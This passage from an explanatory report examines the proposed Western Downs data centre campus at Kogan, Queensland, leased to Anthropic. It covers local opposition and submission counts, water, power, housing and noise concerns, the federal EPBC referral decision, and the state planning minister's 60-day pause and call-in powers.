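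A data centre in Australia would not exempt those customers from American rules, because Anthropic would remain subject to US law wherever it put its computers. In June, US export controls led to the suspension of Australian companies' access to Anthropic's most capable class of models until 1 July, w.media reports.

Because the data centre is meant for inference, the lease is also separate from the copyright dispute, which is mainly about training models on Australian books, music and journalism. An OpenAI executive said in September that the company could not invest in training centres in Australia under current copyright law, AAP reported. Anthropic has lobbied for changes to the same law, but it signed its lease without getting them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told AAP that data centre investments gave the companies leverage over copyright. If so,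 Anthropic has another reason to pursue the project, although there is no evidence that it has linked the project to copyright changes.

Anthropic's public welcome of the pause is therefore believable. A few months' delay would do the company little harm, and a dispute with the state government could do more.

### What the campus would lose without Anthropic

Anthropic is the campus's only tenant. If it left before construction, the most the owner could borrow for the first building in the example above would fall from A$1.9 billion to nothing, and few owners would spend A$3.6 billion of their own money on a building with no customer. The other three buildings would also be harder to lease and finance, because a leased first building gives new tenants and lenders confidence.

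The site would still keep much of its value because it would be next to a major substation and WDDP's application would remain before the council. In Queensland, a development approval belongs to the land, not the tenant, so another AI company could use it. The 555 MW contract at CDC and Anthropic's own tender suggest that a replacement would not be hard to find while demand stays this strong. A new tenant with a better credit rating might even make the building easier to finance, but it would probably want design changes, and negotiating a new lease could take many months.

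A refusal or a very long delay would do more damage than losing the tenant, because Zerra DC would then have nothing to offer a replacement tenant. The outstanding conditions might let Anthropic withdraw in that case, and any sunset date in the lease would limit how long the developer can wait for the council.

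## Local opposition and the replies to it, August to November 2026

Nearly everyone who wrote to Western Downs Regional Council about the campus opposed it or asked for a delay. A petition against it gathered almost 25,000 signatures between August and the end of November, The Queenslander reports. The petition started before Anthropic's name became public, and most of the objections concern water, power, housing and land, which any data centre of this size would affect. EconoTimes reports that concern grew after Anthropic was named as the tenant in mid-September.

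### Who wanted a refusal and who wanted a delay

The group Western Downs Says Pause asks for a delay. Its spokeswoman, Angela Prenzler, called on the state government to listen to locals and objected that no level of government had specific laws to prevent or limit the effects of such a project. The Queenslander does not quote her asking for the campus to be refused.

Liza Balmain, a farmer and spokeswoman for Save our Darling Downs, told The Queenslander in September that nobody had explained exactly where the campus would get its water and power. She thought five good seasons had made people complacent about drought, and that in 2019, a dry year, "there would be more willingness to put the brakes on". She sounded more hostile to the project than Prenzler, but both asked for caution and answers.

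According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026), 595 submissions either opposed the campus or asked for a delay until the developer had cleared certain environmental hurdles. The published figures do not count the two groups separately. The hurdles may have included the federal environmental decision, which was still pending when submissions closed.

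The council must eventually approve the application, with or without conditions, or refuse it. People who want answers first might accept an approval with strict conditions on water, noise and power, but those who want no data centre at Kogan would not.

| Who | What they want | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Western Downs Says Pause | A delay, and attention to local views | The Queenslander |
| Save our Darling Downs | Answers on water and power | The Queenslander |
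| Petition signers | No data centre, according to the press description of the petition | The Queenslander |
| 595 people or groups who made submissions | Refusal or delay, in unknown proportions | Reuters |
| Mayor Andrew Smith | The jobs, if the project passes its assessment | The Queenslander |
| Premier David Crisafulli | The investment and the jobs | The Queenslander |

The best-known supporters hold public office or have a stake in the project. They include Crisafulli, the developer and presumably the Wambo Cattle Company, which owns the land. Smith's position is more awkward because he leads the council that must decide whether to approve the campus. He said the council could not base that decision on the number of jobs, but called the promised 1,000 or more permanent jobs "massive, for our region".

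A large industry had moved onto the district's farmland before. Whiteman describes a huge gas field beneath its cropping soils. Landholders in southern Queensland fought gas companies over wells and groundwater from about 2010, and the Lock the Gate Alliance, a national network of farmers and environmentalists, grew out of such disputes. Many farmers near Kogan have therefore heard a developer's assurances about water before.

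### The two counts of submissions

The count of 598 submissions comes from a filing on behalf of the developer, Zerra DC. Zerra DC has no reason to exaggerate opposition to its own project, so the count is unlikely to be too high. The filing also concedes that many submissions "raise reasonable matters regarding water, power, noise, roads, housing" and the project's scale. The higher count appeared ten days later in an article by Howland, who does not give a source for it.

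| | Developer's filing | Howland |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 598 | 627 |
| Objecting or asking for a delay | 595 | 625 |
| Supporting or neutral | 3 | 2 |
| Share objecting or asking for a delay | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Late submissions alone cannot explain the difference. The total rose by 29, but the number objecting or seeking a delay rose by 30, so at least one supportive or neutral submission must have been removed or moved into that group. It was most likely the neutral one, since a letter that only asks questions could count as a request for delay.

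The other 29 may have arrived late or lacked something the law requires, such as a name, an address or reasons for the objection. Queensland councils can accept submissions with such defects, so a council's list can be longer than a list of valid submissions. Or one list may count a joint letter once while the other counts each person who signed it. Neither explanation is confirmed.

The discrepancy barely changes the overall picture of opinion, but anyone whose submission was defective may have no right to appeal to a court against an approval.

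### Why the numbers do not measure local opinion

Reuters' headline refers to opposition from residents, but the filing gives the number of submissions, which anyone may make on a Queensland development application, wherever they live. The published figures don't show how many came from the Western Downs.

Many of the petition's signers must live outside the Western Downs. The district has about 35,000 residents, perhaps 26,000 of them adults, so nearly every adult would have had to sign for all the signatures to be local. The Queenslander doesn't report where the signers live or who runs the petition. People in Brisbane have a legitimate interest in the electricity grid, but they would not live with the traffic or compete for houses in Dalby.

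The petition is also part of a wider campaign. According to a Victorian petition, *stop the clyde north data center development*, petitions against data centres across Australia have gathered 197,000 signatures, including more than 34,000 in Victoria. If that total includes the Western Downs petition, it accounts for about one signature in eight. Some people probably signed more than one petition, so the number of people who signed is likely lower.

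Even a count of local submissions would not show what most residents think, because people choose whether to write. Opponents have a strong reason to write, while someone who mildly favours the campus may not bother. The council would receive 595 objections if 40% of the district's 26,000 adults opposed the campus and about one opponent in 17 wrote, or if 80% opposed it and about one in 35 wrote.

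Submissions are better evidence of how strongly people feel and what they want the council to examine. Only two submissions supported the project, despite the 1,400 jobs promised. Zerra DC could have encouraged likely supporters to write, but it either did not try or had little success.

A survey avoids the problem because the pollster chooses whom to ask. A random sample of 400 adults would usually measure opinion in the district to within about five percentage points. Neither Howland nor The Queenslander cites such a survey. The July YouGov poll for the Climate Council was national and did not ask about Kogan. Someone who wants data centres to fund renewable power could still welcome the campus.

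US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, by CNBC's count, but Queensland does not put development applications to a vote.

### Water

Balmain asked where the water would come from in a drought, with El Niño conditions already strengthening. The application addresses this for the finished buildings, which would need very little water, but not for construction.

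She also pointed out that a bigger population would need water, which may be the stronger objection. If 1,400 workers moved to the district in households averaging 2.5 people, and each person used 250 litres a day, the newcomers would use about 875,000 litres a day, 13 times the 66,000 litres that the four buildings would use on the higher reading of the application. With 286 workers, the most that seems consistent with the developer's traffic forecast, the figure would still be nearly three times the buildings' use. Some workers would already live locally, so the increase would be smaller, but it would draw on town supplies.

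Toowoomba Regional Council, which governs the neighbouring district to the east, voted unanimously on 18 August to draft a policy that would ban new data centres on its network from using drinking water in their operations (w.media, *Queensland council moves to protect drinking water as data centre enquiries mount*, 2026). The draft is due by February 2027. A similar rule in the Western Downs would hardly affect the campus, which has no town main nearby, and would not reduce the water used by new residents.

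### Power supply and household bills

In September the Climate Council said the campus would use three times as much electricity as Brisbane's 1.4 million residents and add 6.6 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Its chief executive, Amanda McKenzie, compared the emissions to putting more than two million extra cars on the roads.

The two figures are consistent. At Queensland's current emissions of about 0.66 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 6.6 million tonnes corresponds to 10 TWh a year. A third of that, shared among 1.4 million people, is about 2.4 megawatt-hours each, a normal amount for household use, so the comparison seems to leave out Brisbane's offices, shops and factories. Ten TWh is also plausible for the finished campus, whereas the Climate Council's November estimate of 8.3 million tonnes implies a campus running closer to full power.

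Crisafulli's argument that data centres will help bring new power online only partly answers residents' worries about their bills. Those worries remain valid until the developer names its power suppliers or federal law requires matching supply.

### Housing and the workers' village

EconoTimes lists pressure on local housing among residents' concerns. The developer's answer is the workers' village, which would keep most construction workers out of the rental market. Smith expected construction could create more than 2,000 jobs. If all of those were on site, at least 500 workers would not fit in the village and would need other housing, unless they already lived locally.

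The temporary village would not help the permanent staff. A district of 35,000 people has roughly 14,000 households, so 1,000 new ones would add about 7%. Housing for them would have to be built or become vacant over four to six years, which is manageable if somebody plans for it. If the new households arrived suddenly at the end of construction, they would push up rents.

The arguments about housing and jobs both depend on how many people will work at the campus, which is uncertain. If it employs 1,000 people or more, Dalby will need many more houses unless most of the workers already live there. If the traffic forecast is right and far fewer people work on site, the project will put little pressure on housing but also bring little benefit to the district.

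In their joint statement on the pause, Zerra DC and Anthropic promised "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home". Hiring people who already live in the district would create little demand for housing, but their training in electrical work, cooling and computer maintenance would have to start well before the buildings open. The statement, as quoted in The Queenslander, doesn't give a number of apprenticeships or local jobs.

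### Farmland

Agriculture is the area's biggest employer, and Whiteman notes that the local vertosols, heavy clay soils that hold water well, can grow crops all year. Losing such land is a reasonable concern, but the property's 725 hectares are only about 0.02% of the council district. The planning scheme reserves the site for heavy industry, and it already has a cattle feedlot on it.

Closing the feedlot could affect grain growers more than losing the land would. Whiteman saw 16,000 cattle there. If each ate 8 kg of grain a day, they would eat about 47,000 tonnes a year, which local farmers may now be supplying. Other feedlots would probably buy some of that grain, and Wambo could move the cattle to another property, so the effect depends as much on Wambo's plans as on the data centre.

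A gas plant would pose a different risk to neighbouring farms. The owners of a 340-hectare beef farm at Burradoo, New South Wales, are fighting a planned gas plant and the expansion of nearby data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Farm raising beef for tables around the world faces threat* (2026). Residents fear air pollution and contaminated water, and want renewable power, consultation and slower approvals. The same fears could arise at Kogan if Zerra DC decided to build a gas plant there.

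### Noise and traffic

Air cooling needs many large fans, which run day and night, but the site's size would reduce the noise at its boundary. If the 725-hectare property were square, it would be about 2.7 km on each side, and buildings in the middle would be about 1.35 km from the boundary. Noise from a single source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a level of 60 decibels at 100 metres would drop to about 37 at the boundary. That is similar to a quiet library, but still audible outdoors on a calm night in the country. The real level depends on the fans, the wind and where the buildings stand.

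The Queenslander reports that the plans also include backup generators but doesn't say how many. The developer CDC has proposed a similar project at Gregadoo, near Wagga Wagga in New South Wales, with four buildings totalling 1.4 GW. It is closer in size to the Western Downs campus than the Cooke Plains project is. The petition *Stop the proposed Gregadoo data centre* says the Gregadoo project would have 384 diesel generators and 6,400 tonnes of stored diesel. At the same ratio, the Western Downs campus would need about 395 generators. They would rarely run at the same time, but operators have to test them regularly.

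According to the Gregadoo petition, three homes are within 500 metres of the Gregadoo site. Kogan's industrial zoning should make noise easier to control there. The council could set noise limits at the nearest houses, require the operator to measure noise after opening, and restrict generator tests to daytime.

Distance gives less protection from traffic, because trucks have to reach the site on roads that other people use. The developer's forecast for peak construction works out to one heavy-vehicle movement every three minutes over a 12-hour day. Even if some of the material came by rail to the Dalby siding, it would travel the last 35 km by road.

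### The lack of a specific law

Prenzler's complaint about the law was largely right, since neither Queensland nor the federal government had finished its rules for data centres. But the council could already use general planning law to refuse the campus or impose conditions on it.

The campaign *NO DATA CENTRES IN IPSWICH* opposes a ten-storey data centre proposed for Swanbank, in Ipswich, west of Brisbane. Maps show the land as core koala habitat. The campaign's organisers report that the application is subject only to code assessment, so residents lack the formal say and the appeal rights that people in the Western Downs had under impact assessment.

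The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, wants to keep the existing state and council processes and opposes a separate federal one. It proposed a single point of entry to coordinate assessments and avoid duplication, according to AAP's *Don’t scare off data centre investment* (2026). That would save developers time, but it would not fill the gaps Prenzler described.

### Other Australian disputes in 2026

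Local opposition had already stopped or delayed data centres elsewhere:

| Project | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman, Sydney, A$1.2 billion | The company abandoned it in September after strong local opposition | Constantin |
| NEXTDC's M3 centre, Melbourne | The network company Jemena paused power-line work in October because of community opposition | AAP |
| A centre in the Blue Mountains, west of Sydney | The developer applied in April and had stepped back by July | The petition against it |

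The developer in the Blue Mountains left open the possibility of a revised proposal with earlier consultation, according to *Stop Data Centres Blue Mountains*. The campaign credits public pressure for the developer's retreat. In the Northern Territory, another developer dropped its schedule, according to the Otago Daily Times headline *Australian outback data centre pulls timeline*, which does not include a reason.

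Goodman could give up one site more easily than Zerra DC could. It has other projects, including the A$5 billion Project Atlas in western Sydney, and the centre it abandoned would have cost less than a tenth of the Western Downs construction budget. Zerra DC and its partners have a signed tenant and a site beside a major substation, so they have more reason to offer changes and wait.

The M3 case shows that opponents can delay a data centre by objecting to the power lines it needs, even if they don't win a planning decision. NEXTDC's shares fell by more than 40% after Jemena's announcement. The Western Downs campus is less exposed to such a delay because it is close to the Braemar substation, unless the wider network needs upgrades.

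Some campaigners and councils want a general halt to data centre development. Information Age's *Councils push for data centre pause amid 'significant concerns'* (2026) reports that councils urged governments to stop developments until national standards were ready. AAP's *Community demands moratorium on data centre approvals* (2026) reports that groups from across New South Wales rallied in Sydney in early December for a nationwide pause on approvals.

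Independent senator David Pocock thought communities were getting too little in return for hosting data centres. He proposed a 5% levy, which the Parliamentary Budget Office estimated would raise A$500 million by 2030. A national levy could give Dalby no more than any other town unless the law reserved part of the money for host districts.

The Business Council warned that complex and inconsistent regulation would send investment to other countries and reduce Australia's productivity. Developers do face different rules in each state, and investors can take their money elsewhere, at least before construction starts. But work on the M3 power lines stopped for reasons other than strict rules, and clear standards might reduce opposition as well as developers' costs.

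The Business Council also said that developers already consult communities, First Nations peoples, councils and nearby businesses early enough to inform their planning. Zerra DC's response to the submissions casts some doubt on this. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the submissions "reinforce that people want a greater say in how the project develops". Three months after lodging its application, the company was expanding its consultation and planned to report the changes people asked for.

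Anthropic declined to comment on the submissions. Constantin reports that Queensland is preparing to make developers show community support. That will be difficult for Zerra DC if opinion in the district resembles the submissions.

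## The federal environmental decision of 25 November 2026

On 25 November the National Environmental Protection Agency decided that the campus did not need a full assessment under the EPBC Act. Sean gives the project number as EPBC 2026/10667 and counts 58 days from the start of the referral on 28 September to the decision. The agency had to decide only whether the campus was likely to have a significant impact on something the Act protects.

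### How the test works

The Act protects only the matters it lists. The Queensland Law Handbook gives them as:

- world heritage and national heritage places
- wetlands of international importance, called Ramsar wetlands after the treaty that covers them
- threatened species and threatened ecological communities, such as a rare type of woodland
- migratory species
- Commonwealth marine areas and the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park
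- the environment, where a nuclear action such as a uranium mine could harm it
- water resources, but only where coal seam gas or large coal mining could affect them

A developer whose project may significantly affect one of these must refer it to the regulator by sending a description of the work and its likely effects. Many developers also refer projects they expect to pass, because going ahead without a required approval is an offence and a referral settles in advance whether they need approval.

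Australian courts treat an impact as significant if it is important or notable in its context, so the same work can have a significant impact in one place but not in another. The Federal Court considered this in October in *Kemp Attrill v State of South Australia* (2026), a case about removing 585 trees from the Adelaide park lands for a golf course. In assessing whether the removal would significantly affect the grey-headed flying fox, a vulnerable species, the court considered how much other food the animals could reach from a nearby camp.

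Under federal guidelines, a significant impact is "likely" if there is a real chance of it, even if that chance is 50% or less.

Parliament rewrote much of the Act in late 2025, but the law firm Maddocks explains that the process still has two steps. The regulator first decides whether a project is a controlled action, and only then chooses how to assess it. A referral can end in four ways:

| Result | What it means for the developer |
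|---|---|
| Not a controlled action | No further federal assessment, as long as the project stays as described |
| Not a controlled action if carried out in a particular manner | The same, but the developer must follow stated measures, such as keeping machinery out of a patch of habitat |
| Controlled action | A full assessment, and no work until the project has an approval |
| Unacceptable impact | The developer has to withdraw or change the project |

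### What the agency decided

The campus got the first result. *Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval* (Howland, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that the campus was "unlikely to have a significant impact on matters of national environmental significance". This is the wording of the legal test and would fit any project that passed, so it reveals little about why this one did.

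Howland names no species or habitats. Most of the list can't apply at Kogan, which is far from the sea and has no nuclear project, so threatened species and woodland were probably the main issue. Two candidates are the koala, which is endangered in Queensland, and brigalow, an acacia woodland that farmers have cleared from most of its former range in the state's inland. Brigalow is listed among the threatened communities in a site search that the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry released for an earlier matter. There is no public confirmation that the agency considered either at Kogan.

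Neither Howland nor Sean mentions a requirement to carry out the work in a particular way. If there is none, the decision puts no federal conditions on how the developer clears land or builds.

The agency opened on 1 July 2026 under its first chief executive, John Bradley, according to Allens' *Federal environmental reform*. Allens adds that the environment minister cannot direct the chief executive. But the Act still assigns several decisions to the minister, so the agency may have made this one as the minister's delegate.

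Sean's figure of 1.44 GW across four buildings comes from the developer's referral, so the decision does not cover the six-building design. An on-site gas power station might also need its own referral, unless this one included it.

The decision may also expire. Under a new section of the Act, a "not a controlled action" decision lapses after five years if the project has not substantially commenced, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act reforms*. Decisions made before the reform took effect are exempt. If the new section applies here, the developer has until 25 November 2031 to substantially commence the project.

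### Why this was not an environmental approval

Howland's headline and opening sentence both say the campus received environmental approval. In law, an approval is a different decision, made under a different section of the Act. A gazette notice on the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) lists "actions determined as not requiring approval" under section 75, and has a separate heading for decisions on approval under section 133. Similarly, the federal environment department (DCCEEW)'s *Notification of referral decision* for a 500 MW battery at Hopeland, also in the Western Downs, gives the result as "not controlled action" rather than as an approval.

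The Hopeland Solar Farm, between Dalby and Chinchilla, did need approval. Its developer, Pacific Partnerships (2025), described the steps. A consultant wrote up the project, its environmental impacts and the plans to reduce or offset them. The department checked that the documents were adequate, and the public could then review them. The minister or a delegate could decide whether to approve the solar farm only after that review.

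The Western Downs campus did not go through this process. Nobody had to publish a federal impact assessment, and no federal official weighed the project's harm against its benefits. The Act does not allow the regulator to consider benefits at the referral stage, so the promised 1,400 jobs could not have helped the developer's case.

The federal government, like journalists, uses the word "approved" loosely. In DCCEEW's *Fast approval for Western Downs battery*, it announced that it had "approved" a 400 MW battery near Chinchilla in 19 days. A full assessment takes far longer, so this was almost certainly a referral decision too.

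### Local concerns outside the test

Most of what residents wrote to the council about has no place in the federal test:

| Concern | Does the Act protect it? | What could have brought it into the test |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply and household bills | No | Nothing |
| Housing | No | Nothing at this stage, because social and economic matters count only if a project needs approval |
| Water | Only from coal and gas extraction | Harm to a Ramsar wetland or a threatened species |
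| Greenhouse emissions | No | Evidence that the campus would be a substantial cause of harm to a protected matter |
| Noise and traffic | No | Disturbance of a threatened or migratory species |
| Loss of farmland | No | Threatened species or native vegetation on the land |

The 2025 reforms did not add power prices, housing or emissions to the list of protected matters. The Parliamentary Library's *Environment Protection Reform Bill 2025* summarises the package of seven bills, which introduced national environmental standards, a rule against "unacceptable impacts" and a requirement for projects to leave nature with a net gain. These changes affect how the regulator judges harm to protected matters and what a developer must do about that harm.

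The one change to the list concerned water. Resources Review's *Gas projects face new federal scrutiny* reports that the reform would extend the water protection to all gas projects, though the Queensland Law Handbook's list, updated in May 2026, still refers only to coal seam gas and large coal mines. Neither version covers a data centre. A gas plant at the campus would also fall outside the rule, which applies to extracting gas, not burning it. New wells drilled to supply the plant could need their own federal assessment.

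Gas was the main issue in another data centre referral that month. Williamson (2026) reports in *EPBC fields tsunami of submissions on renewables-backed data centre* that the project drew 481 submissions after a campaign against its gas plans and fracking. If those plans include extraction, objectors there can raise concerns about water with the federal regulator in a way that people near Kogan could not.

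Emissions are the hardest omission to defend, because the Climate Council estimates that the campus would cause more emissions than a big coal power station. Climate change harms many of the species and places on the list, including the Great Barrier Reef, but the Act counts an indirect effect only if the project is a substantial cause of it. The Environment Council of Central Queensland argued that the minister had to reconsider how emissions from two coal mines would harm protected places, and it lost in the Federal Court in 2023 and again on appeal. The argument is weaker for a data centre than for a coal mine, because most of a data centre's emissions come from power stations that other companies own.

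The reforms also require developers to disclose estimated emissions during a full assessment. As the campus did not need one, that duty never arose.

### Whether two months was too fast

Howland writes that the agency took "just two months" to decide, despite the overwhelming opposition in submissions to the council. Those submissions were part of the council's process, and the number of objections does not determine the outcome of a federal referral. Joe Rafalowicz of Greenpeace Australia Pacific called it "frankly absurd" that the proposal had been "waved through", and wanted a moratorium on new data centres until Australia has national legislation.

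Rafalowicz also said the campus would use more energy than six million homes. The claim seems to be based on the 3.24 GW figure for six buildings. Over a full year, that would be about 4.7 megawatt-hours for each of six million homes, a normal amount for a household. The four buildings in the application would more plausibly use 8–13 TWh a year, enough for 1.7–2.8 million homes at the same rate.

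The agency took about 41 business days, or two months, to make the referral decision. This was not unusually quick, since the Act has long set 20 business days as the standard time. The agency can pause that period to ask a developer for more information, which may explain the difference.

Several energy projects in Queensland, including the Chinchilla battery, moved faster. A solar farm near Toowoomba got its decision in 19 days, according to DCCEEW's *Dunmore Solar Farm receives swift environmental approval*. The Supernode North battery near Townsville took 41 days, according to Renew Economy's *EPBC gives green tick to massive Queensland battery in just 41 days*. The Hopeland Solar Farm was much slower. Its reference number dates from 2023, and it got federal clearance in May 2026, according to AltEnergy's *Solar farm approved within downtown coal seam gas country, Queensland* (2026).

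| Project | Capacity | Time to federal decision | Full assessment? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery near Chinchilla | 400 MW | 19 days | Almost certainly not | DCCEEW |
| Dunmore Solar Farm | 300 MW | 19 days | Almost certainly not | DCCEEW |
| Supernode North battery | 780 MW | 41 days | No | Renew Economy |
| Western Downs Digital Park | 1,440 MW | 58 days | No | Sean |
| Hopeland Solar Farm | 250 MW | At least 28 months | Yes | AltEnergy |

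The smallest project took the longest. The test depends on what lives on the land and how much of it the developer would disturb, so a project's cost and megawatts don't determine how hard its referral is. A solar farm can cover several hundred hectares, whereas the floor space of the data centres would equal less than 3% of the Kogan property.

The government explained the two 19-day decisions by pointing out that both projects would use previously cleared land. A similar reply to the critics, that the site is already cleared and industrial, probably applies at Kogan given the feedlot and the industrial zoning, but press reports do not quote the agency or Zerra DC making it. Whiteman describes the site as behind the feedlot, not under the cattle pens, so the pens do not show how much native vegetation the work would affect. And Hopeland needed a full assessment although it lies in the middle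 of a coal seam gas district.

The criticism is therefore stronger against the law than against the agency. On the available evidence, the agency spent a reasonable amount of time on a narrow question. Greenpeace's underlying complaint is that no federal law requires a broader assessment, and the energy rules that the federal government plans for data centres would require only part of one.

### What was still undecided on 25 November

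Western Downs Regional Council had not been legally required to wait for the federal decision. It approved the Hopeland Solar Farm in September 2017, more than eight years before the solar farm received federal clearance, AltEnergy reports. Some submissions wanted environmental hurdles cleared first. If the federal referral was one of them, the decision removed that reason for delay.

The council's decision was now the main one outstanding, because it would determine whether anyone could build a data centre on the site. It was also the only pending decision in which officials could consider the campus's effects on water, housing, noise and roads together. The developer still needed a grid connection, and its tenant's lease was still conditional.

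Two days later, Bleijie ordered the council to wait. No public evidence shows that the federal decision prompted his order. The order's reasons, as reported by The Queenslander, do not mention the decision. Howland mentions it in reporting the pause but does not link the two. The state may have been waiting for the federal decision, or it may have been preparing the order since submissions closed on 11 November.

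## The direction of 27 November 2026 and the power to call in

Bleijie published his order to the council on Friday 27 November 2026, in extraordinary issue no. 72 of the Queensland Government Gazette. The order is a direction, which makes the council wait but leaves the application with it. The planning minister also has a stronger power, the call-in, which lets him decide the application himself and ends most rights of appeal. By early December there was no sign that Bleijie had used the call-in, although some reports of the pause mention the two powers together.

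### The order and the reasons for it

The council must not decide the application for 60 business days. According to The Queenslander, Bleijie wrote in the notice that the campus was "a complex and significant project" because of its potential social, economic and environmental impacts, including on electricity supply and water security.

Most of this wording is standard. Bleijie paused three wind farm applications in January 2025, and in the Queensland Government Gazette's *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016* (2025) he called them "complex and significant projects" with the same three kinds of impact. That sentence did not mention electricity supply or water security, so these two subjects are the best indication of what the state wants to examine at Kogan.

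Electricity is a better reason than water, because a rural council cannot judge whether the state's grid can supply the campus, and the finished buildings would use little water.

### The legal basis

Press reports do not give the section number, but section 95(1)(b) of Queensland's *Planning Act 2016* fits the direction. In the May 2025 version of the Act, it lets the minister direct a council not to decide a current application for a stated period of at least 20 business days. Bleijie relied on section 95 for the wind farms. The section also lets the minister direct a council to decide by a certain date, or to attach particular conditions to any approval.

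The minister may use these powers only if an application involves, or is likely to involve, a state interest. This limit is loose, because a state interest is anything the minister considers to affect an economic or environmental interest of the state or part of it, or the achievement of the Act's purpose, according to *An alternative way to challenge development*, a 2019 fact sheet from the Environmental Defenders Office. An A$32 billion project that affects the grid clearly qualifies.

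The minister doesn't have to consult anyone before giving a direction, but must set out the reasons and the state interest. The council must comply. If it doesn't, the minister can take that into account when deciding whether to use another power, such as a call-in.

The minister must also table a report in parliament within 14 sitting days, with a copy of the direction and an account of the matters considered. Bleijie did so for the wind farms in the Queensland Government's *Report to the Legislative Assembly*. Parliament sits for only part of the year, so the report on the Western Downs could appear after the pause ends.

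A direction not to decide stops the whole formal process, including any deadlines. The process resumes from the same point on the day after the pause ends, so the council loses none of its remaining time. During the pause, state and council officials can still study the project, and Zerra DC can prepare answers to the objections.

### When the pause ends

In the January 2025 notice, Bleijie counted the period from the day after publication. If he did the same here, the first day was Monday 30 November and the sixtieth weekday is 19 February 2027. Four public holidays fall on weekdays in that time: Christmas Day, the Monday after Boxing Day, New Year's Day and Australia Day. The period therefore ends on 25 February at the earliest.

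It could be later still, because planning timetables often leave out ordinary working days around Christmas. The exact date depends on how the Act defines a business day:

| Days left out of the count | Weekdays lost | Last day of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Weekends only | 0 | 19 February 2027 |
| Weekends and public holidays | 4 | 25 February 2027 |
| Also the working days from 26 December to 1 January | 7 | 2 March 2027 |
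| Also the working days from 20 December to 5 January | 13 | 10 March 2027 |

Section 95 has no procedure for extending a pause, but it allows the minister to give a further direction before the period ends. Nothing in the section prevents that direction from being another order not to decide, again for at least 20 business days, and the section sets no maximum. Bleijie could therefore probably prolong the pause, but he would have to publish new reasons, and a long series of such orders would be easier to challenge in court than the first one.

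### Whether a call-in has begun

Howland wrote on 30 November that the council must wait "while the state considers calling it in". She did not mention a formal call-in notice, and neither did The Queenslander or Constantin.

The minister would have to send such a notice to everyone known to have made a submission, about 600 people or groups in this case. The Queensland Government also lists proposed and completed call-ins on its *Ministerial call-ins* page.

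Howland's wording may come from the direction itself. Under the Act, every direction not to decide an application must state that the minister may call in the application, or give a further direction, within the period. Bleijie included that statement in the wind farm notice. The same statement in the new direction would show only that he can legally call in the application, not whether he plans to.

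Even so, he may well be considering it. The summary above *State orders 60-day freeze on huge data centre plans amid community backlash* (Stafford, 2026) calls him Queensland's "call-in czar", and he has used the power against energy projects.

The direction also sets a deadline for Bleijie to call in the application. A minister can normally call in an application even after the council has decided it. But once a minister has ordered a council not to decide, the Act rules out a call-in after the stated period ends. Bleijie would have to invite comments first. If the pause ends on 25 February and he allows ten business days for comments, he must announce the proposed call-in by about 10 February.

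### How a call-in works

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Proposed call-in notice.** The minister sends it to the council, the developer, the people who made submissions and any referral agencies, which are bodies that must assess part of an application. The council's process stops.
2. **Representations.** These people and bodies can argue for or against a call-in. EDO gives the minimum period as five days from the notice. The minister has to consider what they write.
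3. **Call-in notice.** If the minister goes ahead, this notice must follow within 20 business days of the end of the comment period. It gives the reasons and the point from which the assessment will restart.
4. **Reassessment.** The minister can assess the application or tell the council to do so and then decide on the basis of the council's work. Either way the council has to help.
5. **Decision.** The minister has 30 business days after the last procedural step, or 50 with an extension, and must then report to parliament.

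The minister has more freedom than a council in deciding the application. Under section 105 of the Planning Act, the minister may consider anything that seems relevant and need not consider the referral agencies' responses. A council's duties when assessing an application against its planning scheme do not apply to the minister.

The Act lets Bleijie choose where to restart the process, and his choice matters to residents. If he restarted it before the public notice stage, people could comment again, perhaps on a revised plan, whereas after that stage he could rely on the submissions the council already has.

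If he called in the application on 25 February and no earlier step had to be repeated, he would have until about 12 April to decide, or 12 May with the extension. A new round of public comment would push those dates back.

### What happens to appeal rights

A call-in cancels any decision the council has made and ends any appeal against it. According to EDO, the minister's decision is final, and nobody can appeal against it in the Planning and Environment Court.

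| | If the council decides | If the minister decides after a call-in |
|---|---|---|
| People who made valid submissions | Can appeal against an approval | Cannot appeal |
| The developer | Can appeal against a refusal or against conditions | Cannot appeal |
| Review of whether the decision was lawful | Available | Available, perhaps on narrower grounds |

An appeal lets the court reconsider whether the project should go ahead. In judicial review, the judge considers only whether the decision-maker acted lawfully. Gadens lists the usual grounds as jurisdictional error (acting outside one's legal power), unfair procedure and unreasonableness. If a resident won, the same minister would normally decide again and could reach the same result.

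An approval by Bleijie would spare the developer, Zerra DC, an appeal that could take a year or more, during which lenders might hold back their money and Anthropic's lease conditions might expire. But if Bleijie refused the campus, Zerra DC could not appeal to the court, as it could after a refusal by the council.

### Earlier call-ins

An energy project in the same region shows how broad the minister's grounds can be. In the Queensland Government's *Proposed Call In Notice Marmadua Energy Park*, the minister cited the state's interests in economic growth and in development and construction. The formal notice that followed, *Call In Notice Marmadua Energy Park*, also refers to biodiversity, liveable communities and the Darling Downs Regional Plan, which also covers the Western Downs. Almost any large project affects at least one of these interests, so Bleijie could easily find grounds for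 a call-in at Kogan.

An approval does not protect a developer from a call-in. In 2025 Bleijie called in and refused the Moonlight Range wind farm near Rockhampton, which the state's own assessment agency had approved.

A call-in can also end in a compromise. EDO describes an application for a nine-storey building at Bargara, on the coast near Bundaberg, where sea turtles nest. The proposal included 60 apartments, ten townhouses, shops and a rooftop bar. The minister called it in and approved two buildings of up to six storeys, with 55 apartments, the ten townhouses and no commercial space. The apartments also had to limit the light that reached the nesting areas. At Kogan, a minister could approve fewer buildings, or let each one open only when it had a power supply.

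### How the 2025 wind farm pauses ended

The closest precedent for the November order is a set of wind farm directions. On 16 January 2025 Bleijie ordered four-month pauses for the Wongalee, Theodore and Bungaban wind farms. Bungaban is partly in the Western Downs. At least two of the three pauses ended without a call-in.

| Wind farm | Maximum turbines | Native vegetation to clear | Next order | Time to decide |
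|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bungaban | 204 | 6.7 hectares | 5 March 2025 | 20 business days |
| Wongalee | 175 | 2,172 hectares | 4 April 2025 | 26 business days |
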